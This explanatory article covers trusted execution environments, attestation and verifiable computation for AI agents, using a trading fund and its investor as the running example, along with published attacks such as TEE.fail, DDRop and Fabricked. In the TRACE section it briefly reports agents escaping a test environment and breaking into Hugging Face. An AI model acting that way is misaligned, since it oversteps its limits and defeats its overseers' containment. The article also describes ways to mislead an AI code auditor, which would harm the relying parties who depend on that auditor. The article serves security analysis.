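# Trusted execution environments and verifiable computation for AI agents

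## Why an agent's users cannot see what it did

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling outside tools and acting on their results. Companies use agents to book travel, answer customers, write software and manage money. An agent usually runs on a computer that the people relying on it do not control, and whoever controls that computer can change what the agent does or what it appears to have done. Two technologies offer outsiders some evidence of what happened. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to isolate a program and its memory from the machine's own operator, and the processor can sign a statement identifying the program it loaded. Verifiable computation is a family of mathematical methods that let whoever ran a computation convince others that the result is correct. Researchers developed both for ordinary programs and have only recently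 tried to adapt them to agents.

### A trading agent and its investor

o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* describes a fund that runs a trading agent under a mandate from one of its investors. The mandate sets position limits, which cap how much the agent may hold of any one thing, and lists names that it must never trade. At the end of the quarter the investor asks whether the mandate held the whole way through. The fund cannot simply open its books, because the positions are the strategy and the investor also backs competing funds. So it sends a report that it wrote about its own behaviour. The investor can believe the report or pay for an audit, months later, that reconstructs a fraction of the trading. o1Labs is building a cryptographic remedy and has a reason to make the ordinary audit look feeble, but the conflict between checking and secrecy is real enough.

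In a typical run of the agent, a program on the fund's computer assembles a prompt from the instructions, the mandate and the current holdings, and sends it to a language model, often over the internet to the company that serves the model. The reply contains text and perhaps a tool call, which is a structured request such as "fetch the price of this share". The program makes the call, adds the result to the transcript and sends the transcript back to the model. The next reply may contain a request for another figure, and the one after that may contain an order to make a purchase.

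The ordered record of all this is the execution trace. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, write it as

$$\tau = ((y^{(0)}, T^{(0)}), (y^{(1)}, T^{(1)}), \dots, (y^{(n)}, T^{(n)}))$$

where $y^{(j)}$ is the model's text at step $j$ and $T^{(j)}$ holds that step's tool calls, each with the name of the tool, the input and the result. They also built a trading agent of this kind. It takes prices from one public service and market sentiment from another, gets its decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet, and trades on a decentralised exchange. The fund's own program does very little of the work in such a design. But everything the model reads goes through that program, and so does every order the model gives.

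The host is whoever controls the runtime, the software and hardware on which the agent runs. In the example, the host is the fund and any cloud company it rents machines from. The investor is the relying party, who must decide whether to believe a claim about what the agent did. The outside services are the model company, the price feeds and the exchange. A security claim needs a threat model, which states which attackers the claim covers and what they can do. Grigor and colleagues assume that the host is fully malicious but cannot break standard cryptography, and that the outside services behave as advertised.

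### What a dishonest host can do

That assumption about outside services may not hold, because a company that serves a model also hosts it and can swap it for a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how a provider might save money by serving a smaller model of the same family, or a quantised copy (the same model with its numbers stored at lower precision). They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of quantised models from that of the originals, and the classifiers did about as well as chance. Asking the model for its name is not much more reliable, since a hidden prompt can change the answer. A provider can also recognise the questions that auditors tend to ask and send only those to the genuine model.

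There is some evidence that swaps happen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints, the addresses at which a program queries a model, at three grey-market resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers to a set of probing questions with those of known models. At two of the resellers, the "GPT-5" endpoint most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The check was right 96% of the time when the researchers knew which model was answering, so error alone probably doesn't explain eleven failures. However, these resellers were not the official providers, and Zhang and colleagues note that a match supports a substitution but doesn't prove it or establish anyone's intent.

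A provider that substitutes another model for only one reply in ten is harder to catch, because no single reply reveals the swap. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) reports a statistical test that caught swapping at that rate at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test needs 200 replies and a copy of the claimed model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The investor has no such copy if the model is closed.

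The fund has less to gain from using a cheaper model than from other kinds of interference. It can add an instruction to the prompt to ignore the forbidden list, or give the model an invented price. It can discard the model's reply, write an order by hand and attribute it to the agent. Because a language model's output is usually partly random, the fund could also run the agent twenty times on the same morning's data and present only a run that turned out well, without forging anything in it.

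Grigor and colleagues cite developers who posed as their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or authorise salary payments. Their sources are posts on X, so these cases are only allegations, but an ordinary runtime would not prevent either practice.

Security engineers classify the damage an attacker can do as a loss of integrity, confidentiality or availability. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the program, its inputs or its results. Most of the tricks above violate it, although showing only selected genuine runs leaves each run intact and misleads only about the full set. Confidentiality means that nobody reads the data without permission. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) requires both integrity and confidentiality for any agent computation on sensitive data, even when the underlying cloud is compromised.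 Availability means that the system runs and answers when people need it, and little can protect it against a host that can switch the machine off. Grigor and colleagues state that a host may delay or withhold outputs, and that their guarantees apply only to the outputs it eventually delivers.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and the host's own log

The obvious remedy is a log that the fund cannot edit without being detected. Such logs use a few cryptographic tools that every stronger method also uses.

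A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an entirely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. Someone who has only a file's hash can therefore check later whether a copy matches the original.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over some data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly that data, but not that the data is true.

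A commitment fixes data without revealing it. The fund can take its list of positions $m$, append a long random number $r$, and send the investor

$$c = H(m \,\|\, r)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. The fund cannot later produce a different list that fits $c$, and the investor cannot work back from $c$ to the list. The random number is there because the investor could otherwise hash every plausible list until one matched. The fund may open the commitment later by revealing $m$ and $r$. With verifiable computation it can also prove a fact about $m$ and keep the list itself secret.

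Engineers use hashes to chain the entries of a log together. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises an agent's actions from outside the agent's own machine, every row of the log carries the hash

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, e_i)$$

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, $e_i$ is the entry and $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the row before. Anyone who edits or deletes an old row breaks the chain from that point on. A host with full control of the log can of course recompute the entire chain after the edit, and the design of *aiAuthZ* allows for this: such a rewrite is detectable only against a copy of the latest hash that the operator has lodged somewhere it cannot alter. Suppose, then, that the investor receives the latest hash every evening. The fund can no longer rewrite yesterday, but it can still leave things out today.

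*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that better cryptography on the log cannot close this gap. Applied to the fund, the argument compares two possible histories. In one, the agent makes forty trades, all within the mandate, and the fund logs all forty. In the other, the agent makes the same forty trades and one more, in a forbidden security, which the fund does not log. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes, their signatures and the copies sent to the investor. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict for both histories. "The mandate held" is wrong in the second and "the mandate failed" is wrong in the first, so a sound rule must leave the question undecided. A log can still prove a violation, since one authentic entry for a forbidden trade is enough, but it cannot prove that there were none. This holds even though the proof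 assumes a relatively honest host, one that may omit actions but never invents them.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of falsehood on working software. They added a hash chain to the record kept by the coding agent aider, then made aider falsify that record while running. Aider left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28. They also had a language model inspect the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and a second model check its verdicts. They found no framework that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

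A record can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, as released, and its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a record that looks complete.

Even the best of the language models that read the records noticed only about half of the ones the researchers had altered. A separate ledger of the traffic between the agent program and the model, kept outside the agent program, worked far better. It exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. But the researchers ran the environment that kept the ledger in that experiment, and the fund would run the environment for its own agent.

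*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes putting the hashes on a public blockchain, but acknowledges that this can show only that a record existed and has not changed since, not that it is true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar design, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. An older aim in this field, which Crosby and Wallach call forward integrity in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, is to protect whatever a machine logged before an attacker took it over. This does not help if the host was dishonest from the first entry.

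The fund's broker keeps an independent record, which would show whether the agent bought a forbidden security through that broker. The record would also show the fund's trades, from which the investor could work out its positions. An auditor could read the record on the investor's behalf, and that may be good enough for many funds. But the broker does not know which model chose the trades or what the fund had told it.

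### The investor's question, taken apart

The question "Did the mandate hold?" is too coarse to check. Zhao and colleagues require each claim to specify, before anyone reads a record, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would decide the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. For the fund, this starts with stating which edition of the forbidden list applied on which day. The investor then has several separate questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

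- Which program and which model ran? The fund described a particular program, with particular limit checks in it, and named a particular model.
- On which inputs? The right program will make the wrong trades if somebody alters the prompt or replays last week's prices. Assurance that data is the latest version, and not an old one replayed, goes by the name of freshness.
- Was the computation correct? The host might interfere halfway through, or substitute a result of its own at the end.
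- Were the tool results genuine? The price that reached the model may not be the price that the exchange sent.
- Did the fund disclose every run? Twenty runs with perfect evidence for one of them leave the investor where the fund wants the investor to be.
- Did the agent's conduct stay within the mandate? An agent can run exactly as described and still buy a forbidden name, for instance because the program never checked the list.
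- Who saw the data? The investor should not learn the positions, and the fund may not want the cloud company or the model company to learn them either.

Not everyone needs all of these questions answered. Despite its stake in the matter, o1Labs says that logs are enough when only the operator needs convincing, and that signed plain text is enough when none of the data is secret. The investor's case is hard because the investor distrusts the fund's account and is not allowed to see the data behind it.

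The two main solutions are a signed statement about the machine and a proof about the result. For the signed statement, the fund runs the agent inside a TEE, and the processor signs an attestation that contains the hash of the software it loaded. The investor then trusts the chip and its manufacturer instead of the fund. For the proof, the fund commits to its positions and computes a mathematical proof that the agreed program, run on the committed data, gives the answer "within limits". The investor's own computer checks the proof without seeing the positions or trusting any of the fund's machines. The proof covers only the program and data that the two sides agreed on, so a trade that the fund left out of the commitment goes unchecked.

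## What a trusted execution environment attests

Suppose the fund moves its trading agent into a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The investor receives the processor's signed report over the internet and has to work out what she can conclude from it.

### Isolation and measurement

A cloud server usually runs many virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can ordinarily read or change their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, a version of its Secure Encrypted Virtualization, prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that TDX hardware also detects attempts to corrupt the memory,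 rearrange it or restore an old copy. Both work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they assume the protection works.

In Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's own hypervisor sets aside processor cores and memory from the machine that a customer rents, and the customer cannot look inside. But Amazon also supplies the hardware and signs the report. *Where does your trust live?*, by TLSNotary, points out that outsiders therefore have only Amazon's word that the host cannot read the enclave. TLSNotary develops a rival cryptographic method and admits that it is not neutral.

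When the enclave starts, the platform computes a hash of the software it has loaded, and this hash is the measurement. Some platforms also have registers for software that arrives later. A program can add to such a register but cannot overwrite it. To record a new component $x$, the platform replaces the register's value $R$ as follows:

$$R \leftarrow H(R \,\|\, H(x))$$

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they arrived, much as the last hash of a chained log depends on every row.

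The image the platform measures at launch may contain little more than an operating system and a loader. The agent program, its instructions, the mandate and the model's weights may all arrive afterwards, and the attestation report covers them only if the loader adds a measurement of each one to a register.

Even a complete set of measurements describes software only at the moment it loads. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* (2026) separates evidence about the platform, the loaded image and the software's behaviour as it runs. Attestation at launch is well established, but continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined", according to the framework. If an agent starts to misbehave after reading a malicious web page, its launch measurement stays the same.

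### The signed report and the investor's session

When software in the enclave asks for a report, the platform computes a signature

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m, v, d)$$

where $m$ stands for the measurements, $v$ for the firmware version and settings, and $d$ for data that the software in the enclave may choose. The private key $k$ belongs to the platform. The investor has never dealt with this machine before, so she checks a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who holds which key. The vendor publishes a root key and uses its private half to certify intermediate keys, and with those it certifies the key of the individual platform. She needs only the root key to check every link. AMD derives a chip's signing key partly from the firmware version, so a chip with old firmware cannot sign as if it had the new one.

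A valid report might be a month old. To rule this out, the investor picks a random number $n$, called a nonce, which the software must put into $d$ before the platform signs. This shows that the report is recent, but not that the prices the agent read this morning were up to date.

The report must also cover a key for the conversation that follows. Otherwise the fund could run a genuine enclave, forward its report, and answer the investor from an ordinary computer standing next to it. So the enclave creates a key pair, keeps the private key in its own memory, and includes the public key $pk$ in the report. A TDX or SEV-SNP report has only 64 bytes for $d$, so the software typically fills it with a hash:

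$$d = H(n \,\|\, pk)$$

Amazon's attestation document has separate fields for the nonce and the public key. Once the investor has checked the report, she encrypts her messages to $pk$, and only the holder of the matching private key can read them. She must check the report first because an unattested public key could belong to anyone. TLSNotary calls this order "attest, then encrypt".

Secrets should enter the enclave only after this check. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a Key Broker Service, which holds the decryption key for a proprietary model. The enclave sends its evidence to the broker, which releases the key only if the evidence passes. The fund could handle its trading credentials the same way. The investor might well insist on it, because if no other program ever receives the credentials for an account, every order from that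 account came from the attested agent.

### Confidential GPUs and their overhead

A large language model usually runs on GPUs. If the GPU sat outside the protected area, the host could read the prompts and weights there. NVIDIA's confidential mode, available on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, extends the protection to the GPU. The chip starts in a protected state and encrypts its traffic with the main processor. On the multi-GPU Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, the links between the GPUs are also encrypted. The relying party then checks two reports, one from Intel's hardware about the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA's about the GPU, and has to trust both manufacturers.

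How much confidential mode slows a model down depends on the software as well as the chip. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with the mode on and off on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip. Wang, Waqas and Smith tested two smaller models on an older Hopper chip rented from Google Cloud (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026).

| Workload | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
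|---|---|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | four B200s | about 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model, tuned software | eight B200s | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Single-GPU serving, tuned software | one B200 | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Single-GPU serving, software as shipped | one B200 | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
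| Mistral-7B | one H100 | 15.0% less throughput, 21.8% longer wait for the first token | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | one H100 | 17.5% less throughput, 27.8% longer wait for the first token | Wang and colleagues |

The throughput losses in the table are percentages of ordinary throughput, so they differ from the 17.7% and 21.1% that Wang and colleagues report, which are percentages of confidential throughput.

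The software as shipped normally prepares the next step of text generation while the GPU's last result is still on its way back to the processor. Confidential mode makes it wait for that result, which accounts for the 35–39% penalty. Each instruction to start a GPU calculation also crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that issues about 181 such instructions for each step of text generation, and each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When they bundled the whole step into a single submission, the ratio fell to 1.04. The calculations on the GPU itself took almost no extra time. With several GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them adds a delay that bundling doesn't remove, so eight GPUs lose more performance than four.

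Wang and colleagues did not trace their H100 overhead to any part of the system, so their figures don't show that the older chip is inherently slower in confidential mode. They did find that the larger model reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests in this mode, so an operator who extrapolates from measurements under light load may buy too few machines. Neither paper's tests cover the full overhead. The H100 tests ran with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, switched off. The B200 tests omitted the time for attestation and for starting a confidential virtual machine.

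A trading agent that makes a few decisions an hour could tolerate any of these slowdowns. Many agents don't need a confidential GPU, because they send their prompts to a model company over the internet. In that case, the fund's enclave attests to the program that sent the prompt. It can also record that the reply came over an encrypted connection from the company's address. Unless the company also attests its own servers, the fund has to trust the company's claim about which model produced the reply.

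### What the investor may infer

At the start of the quarter, the fund gives the investor the agent's source code and the measurement she should expect. Her computer sends a nonce and gets back a report, a certificate chain and a public key. It checks every signature up to the vendor's root key and confirms that the vendor has not revoked any certificates in the chain. It compares the firmware version with the oldest she will accept and checks that debug mode, which would let the host look inside, is off. Then it compares the measurements with the expected ones and recomputes $H(n \,\|\, pk)$.

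At the end of the quarter she wants to know about all thirteen weeks, but an attestation report describes only a single moment. The program can, however, use the private key that matches $pk$ to sign its own statements, such as "every order from this account complied with edition 4 of the mandate", without the positions leaving the enclave. Her trust in such a statement relies on an argument with seven premises.

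1. The vendor's key is secret. Anyone else who had it could sign a report for a machine that doesn't exist.
2. The isolation holds, so the host can neither read the agent's memory nor alter it.
3. The firmware is current. A report from a chip with a known flaw can be genuine and still worthless.
4. The measurement matches known source code, which she or somebody she trusts has read.
5. The code does what she wants, which here means that it checks every order against the right edition of the forbidden list.
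6. The session ends in the attested machine, and not in another computer that forwards its reports.
7. Someone actually ran the check, and that someone was not the fund.

If all seven premises are true, the agreed program produced the statement, and neither the fund nor the cloud company could read or change its memory at the time. If any premise is false, the argument fails, and she may have no way to tell. Researchers have broken some of these premises on real hardware. The vendor's key could also be misused without a break-in. TLSNotary notes that a government could compel Amazon to use its key and forbid it to tell anyone, and the resulting signature would verify like any other.

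The requirement that someone run the check is easy to miss. When the payments company Peer moved its payment checks into a Nitro enclave, it published software that lets customers verify the attestation. On a phone, however, Peer supplies the program that does the verifying, and the customer cannot see whether it verifies anything. The investor would be in the same position if she read the word "verified" on the fund's website. She could use an outside verification service instead, but then she would have to trust whoever runs it.

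Even the full argument leaves some of her earlier questions unanswered. The fund may trade the forbidden security through a second account. It may run twenty attested agents and show her only the best one. It can also stop the enclave and restart it from an old copy of its stored data, unless the program has an external way to check which copy is the latest. NVIDIA says its architecture doesn't protect against flaws in the application or an operator who refuses to run it.

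The enclave can also make an encrypted connection to a price feed that the agent reads and record which site answered, but this doesn't show that the price is correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, gives the example of a trusted computer that can ensure a report came from a weather website but not that it is raining.

### From a hash to a program that someone has read

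In practice, the weakest step in the argument may be the one from the measurement to the code. A measurement is about a hundred hexadecimal characters, and nobody can tell from them what the program does. TLSNotary calls it "a hash, not a meaning". If the fund supplies both the measurement and the expected value, a match shows only that the fund loaded the program it chose.

The usual remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always yields exactly the same file. Builds aren't normally reproducible, because compilers may insert the date or a folder name, and libraries may change between builds. An engineer has to use a fixed version of every tool and component and remove everything else that varies. Then the investor, or anyone she pays, can build the program from source, compute the measurement and compare it with the one in the report. To know what the program does, she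 still has to read the source or find someone who has.

A signed statement from a build service is easier to obtain. It records that the service produced a particular file from a particular version of the source. The investor then trusts the build service instead of repeating its work. A hash of a model's weights can show that the fund loaded a particular published model, but she has no readable source to work out how the model will behave.

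A fund that wants to keep its trading code secret can split the program in two. A small public part holds the trading credentials and checks each order against the mandate, and the secret part can only propose orders. The investor then needs to read only the public part, provided that the secret part cannot reach the exchange or tamper with the check. This works well for position limits, but less well if the mandate also forbids copying a competitor's strategy, because checking a single order cannot show whether the strategy was copied.

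A more ambitious proposal is to have a language model inside an enclave audit the secret code. The fund and the investor first agree on the auditing model and its exact instructions, and both check the attestation of the enclave that runs them. The fund then sends its source code to the enclave, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave builds the program, computes its measurement and gives the model the agreed question, such as whether any order can reach the exchange without passing the limit check. It signs the measurement and the answer together, then erases the source. The investor checks that the trading agent's report contains the same measurement, without ever seeing the code.

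This would replace a human auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, and it would be cheap enough to repeat for every new version. But the signature shows only that the model gave this answer. Whether the answer is right depends on the model, which the fund could try to mislead with comments in the code it wrote. If the auditor is an openly available model, the fund could test a thousand disguised versions of the code on its own copy and submit one that passes. A closed auditor and a public log of every attempt would each make this harder.

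The auditor may miss flaws even when nobody has practiced evading it. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, the best language model detected only about half of the falsified agent records. Reading code for a bypass is a different task, and stronger models may do much better, but the investor would want to know how often the auditor misses a deliberately planted flaw. The scheme also relies on enclave isolation twice, and a failure in the auditing enclave would reveal the fund's strategy.

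### TRACE

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, took over TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a specification that packages such evidence for agents. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, contributed it, and Linux Foundation (2026) lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute as co-developers. The software's download page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, includes a sample record that shows the format (*TRACE v0.1*).

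| Field | Content in the sample record | Related standard |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | identity of the agent, here a payments processor | SPIFFE |
| `model` | provider, model name, version, hash of the weights | AIBOM formats |
| `runtime` | type of enclave, measurement, address of the vendor's reference data | RATS |
| `policy` | hash of the policy files, version, enforcement mode | none named |
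| `data_class` | the label "confidential" | none named |
| `tool_transcript` | hash of the tool calls and their number | MCP, A2A |
| `build_provenance` | who built the software, hash of the result | SLSA |
| `appraisal` | a verifier's verdict and the policy it applied | EAR |
| `transparency` | address of an entry in a public registry | SCITT |

The record also has a format identifier, the time of issue and a public key. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) standard provides the wrapper for the whole record. RATS defines who produces evidence, who checks it and who relies on the result, and SCITT concerns append-only registries. The novelty is mainly in combining these standards, which would let an investor read records from Intel and AMD machines in the same way.

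The PyPI page describes each field as "independently verifiable". This is plausible for the measurement, which the hardware signs, but less so for `data_class`, a label that a person or program must assign and that no processor can check. The `model` field in the sample names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a hash of its weights, but Anthropic does not release those weights. An enclave that reaches Claude over the internet therefore cannot compute the hash and could only copy a value that somebody supplied.

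The dates in the sample also disagree. Its issue time, given as a Unix timestamp, falls in June 2025, but the registry entry is dated June 2026. The sample is only an illustration, but it shows that a carelessly written record can still have a valid signature.

For the trading fund, a TRACE record could establish that a particular program ran in a genuine enclave with a particular policy file loaded, and that it logged three tool calls. The investor would need the transcript to find out what those calls were, but she isn't allowed to see it. Mboizi (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that a record doesn't prove a model's decisions correct, safe or lawful. According to his account of the project's documentation, TRACE doesn't record the model's chain of thought or protect an enclave from attacks through side channels, such as the timing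 of its operations.

OPAQUE goes further in its advertising. In the company's announcement (OPAQUE, 2026), its chief executive says that companies can prove what models and agents "actually did". The company cites the July incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. TRACE records from that environment might have shown which controls were in force. But the agents did their damage on machines outside it, and a record made inside would at best cover the calls that passed through the recorded boundary.

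In October 2025, OPAQUE offered a runtime with hardware-signed audit reports and a tool for building agents to run on it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A later release added an open standard for identifying agents and a product called Confidential MCP, according to Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0, Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to tools, and TRACE's reference implementation enforces policy where the agent calls a tool through it. OPAQUE's platform relies on the encryption and attestation in AMD's chips, as AMD's *From Risk to Resilience* (2026) explains. OPAQUE tells customers in its slides to "deliver math to your auditor", "not promises", but the math is a signature check, and the meaning of the signature still depends on the chipmaker's promises.

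The backers' enthusiasm is weak evidence that the format works. AMD and Intel sell the chips, and the Technology Innovation Institute is "both an investor and a partner" of OPAQUE, according to the institute's head in Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation to Advance Confidential AI*. The Linux Foundation cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads don't measure how many organisations use the software or how many relying parties have checked a record. The version on PyPI is still a developer preview. The host of the technical work is also uncertain. The August announcements named an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that all mentions of the group had been removed from them.

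*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, addresses the part of the record that TRACE reduces to a hash. It defines a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces, which an attestation can include as evidence. An auditor allowed to see the fund's data could read such a transcript and check it against the hash in a TRACE record.

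## How attestation has been broken

The report that the investor checks is a signature $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m, v, d)$ over the measurements $m$, the firmware version $v$ and some data $d$ from the enclave. The fund could deceive the investor by stealing the key $k$ and signing a false report, by getting a genuine chip to sign the wrong $m$, or by presenting a genuine report while connecting the investor to a different machine. In 2025 and 2026 researchers showed that each of these attacks is possible with technology already in use. Their papers describe laboratory demonstrations, not thefts, although such a theft would leave very little evidence.

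### TEE.fail: a key from a fully patched machine

Intel's and AMD's server enclaves encrypt memory in a way that depends only on a key, the address and the data:

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

Here $K$ is the key that encrypts the memory (not the $k$ that signs reports), $a$ is the address, $P$ is the data, and $C$ is what reaches the memory chips. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same $C$. Someone watching the connection between the processor and its memory cannot decrypt $C$ but can see when it repeats. If a program looks up entries in a table while computing a signature, and its choice of entries depends on the secret key, the repeated values show which entries it chose and so reveal the key.

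In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited this in *TEE.fail* with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. They built their set-up for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the whole attack takes three minutes.

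The researchers targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, an Intel-signed program that attestation depends on under both TDX and SGX. (SGX is Intel's older technology, which protects a single program instead of a virtual machine.) They recovered the program's key from a machine whose attestation status was "UpToDate", the status of a fully trusted machine. With the key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer, whether or not an enclave was running there. The key had a valid certificate, so every signature up to Intel's root key would verify. The investor would have been right that this machine's firmware was current, but wrong to assume that its key was secret.

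A forged Intel report can also undermine GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues tested a language-model front end built on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running ordinary applications inside TDX. They ran it without any enclave protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation because they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. Only the forged Intel report tied that GPU report to their machine. A fund that served an open model from its own hardware could do the same, show the investor both reports, and still read or rewrite every prompt.

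Of the researchers' targets, BuilderNet is probably the most similar to the trading fund. It assembles Ethereum transactions into blocks inside TDX and handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without being detected.

Researchers could sometimes extract secrets without forging an attestation report. Secret, a network for private smart contracts, keeps one master key in the enclaves of all its validators. The researchers obtained this key by watching the memory of a single node, without needing the attestation keys. They also took signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's latest generation of server chips, despite Ciphertext Hiding. This feature conceals encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory connection.

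Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope for the company. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel also indicated to the researchers that it cannot update the memory encryption of existing processors, so the researchers expect the attack to keep working for the foreseeable future.

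### DDRop: old data that still decrypts

Another weakness of the encryption formula is that it contains no date or counter, so data the processor wrote an hour ago still decrypts correctly now, even if the processor has since tried to replace it. The memory therefore has no guarantee of freshness. This contradicts Asad and Grunseid, who say that TDX hardware detects an attempt to restore an old copy.

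In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that discards chosen writes on their way to memory. The old contents stay in place, and the processor later reads them as if they were new. The parts cost $159 per device, excluding labour and development. Someone must visit the server once, for a matter of minutes, to install it. The attacker then works entirely through software, with control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine.

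The TEE.fail equipment could only observe memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. DDRop runs at full speed. Battering RAM, a 2025 attack, had already altered memory contents on servers with older DDR4 modules, but the design of newer DDR5 modules blocks its method. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers believe DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it.

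On TDX, the lost writes let a virtual machine under the attacker's control reach memory outside its own. The researchers used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in plain text and then restore the original settings, leaving the victim's attestation status unchanged. They also started their own virtual machine with a backdoor in it and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The platform then signed a valid report containing the false measurement, without the researchers having stolen a key.

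TDX has a default setting called logical integrity and a stronger one called cryptographic integrity. The stronger setting prevents tampering between virtual machines whose memory is encrypted with different keys, so it would stop the attack on the victim's debug mode. It does not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. It therefore helps a hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine and worries about a break-in, but it does not address the investor's worry that the fund, which starts the virtual machine itself, has started the wrong one.

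SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD both consider DDRop outside their threat models because it needs physical access. DDRop had a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP than on Intel's TDX. The researchers say no simple software patch is possible for any of the affected technologies.

### Fabricked and Mior: forged reports without opening the server

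Some attacks on AMD's chips need no physical access, so AMD cannot give the same answer to them. Its server chips contain a small secure processor that runs AMD's firmware, sets up SEV-SNP and signs the attestation reports. A table in main memory records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and the hardware checks this table before it allows an access. The secure processor must first fill the table with safe values, which travel over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. The motherboard maker's start-up firmware configures some of the network's routes, and AMD treats that firmware as untrusted in its threat model.

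In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found that a host that controlled the start-up firmware and the hypervisor could divert the secure processor's writes away from the table. The set-up still finished without an error, but the table held whatever the host had put there. This was possible partly because AMD's design relied on the start-up firmware to lock the routes, and the secure processor did not check that it had. The secure processor's requests for main memory also followed the routing rules for peripheral devices before the rules for memory, contrary to what the documentation had led the researchers to expect.

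They then started a modified program and made the secure processor report the original program's measurement. This worked every time. In another experiment, they switched a virtual machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation, which took an average of 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 trials. In that case, the report would be accurate when the investor checked it, but the protection could be gone a moment later. The virtual machine cannot detect the change, so it could not alert her.

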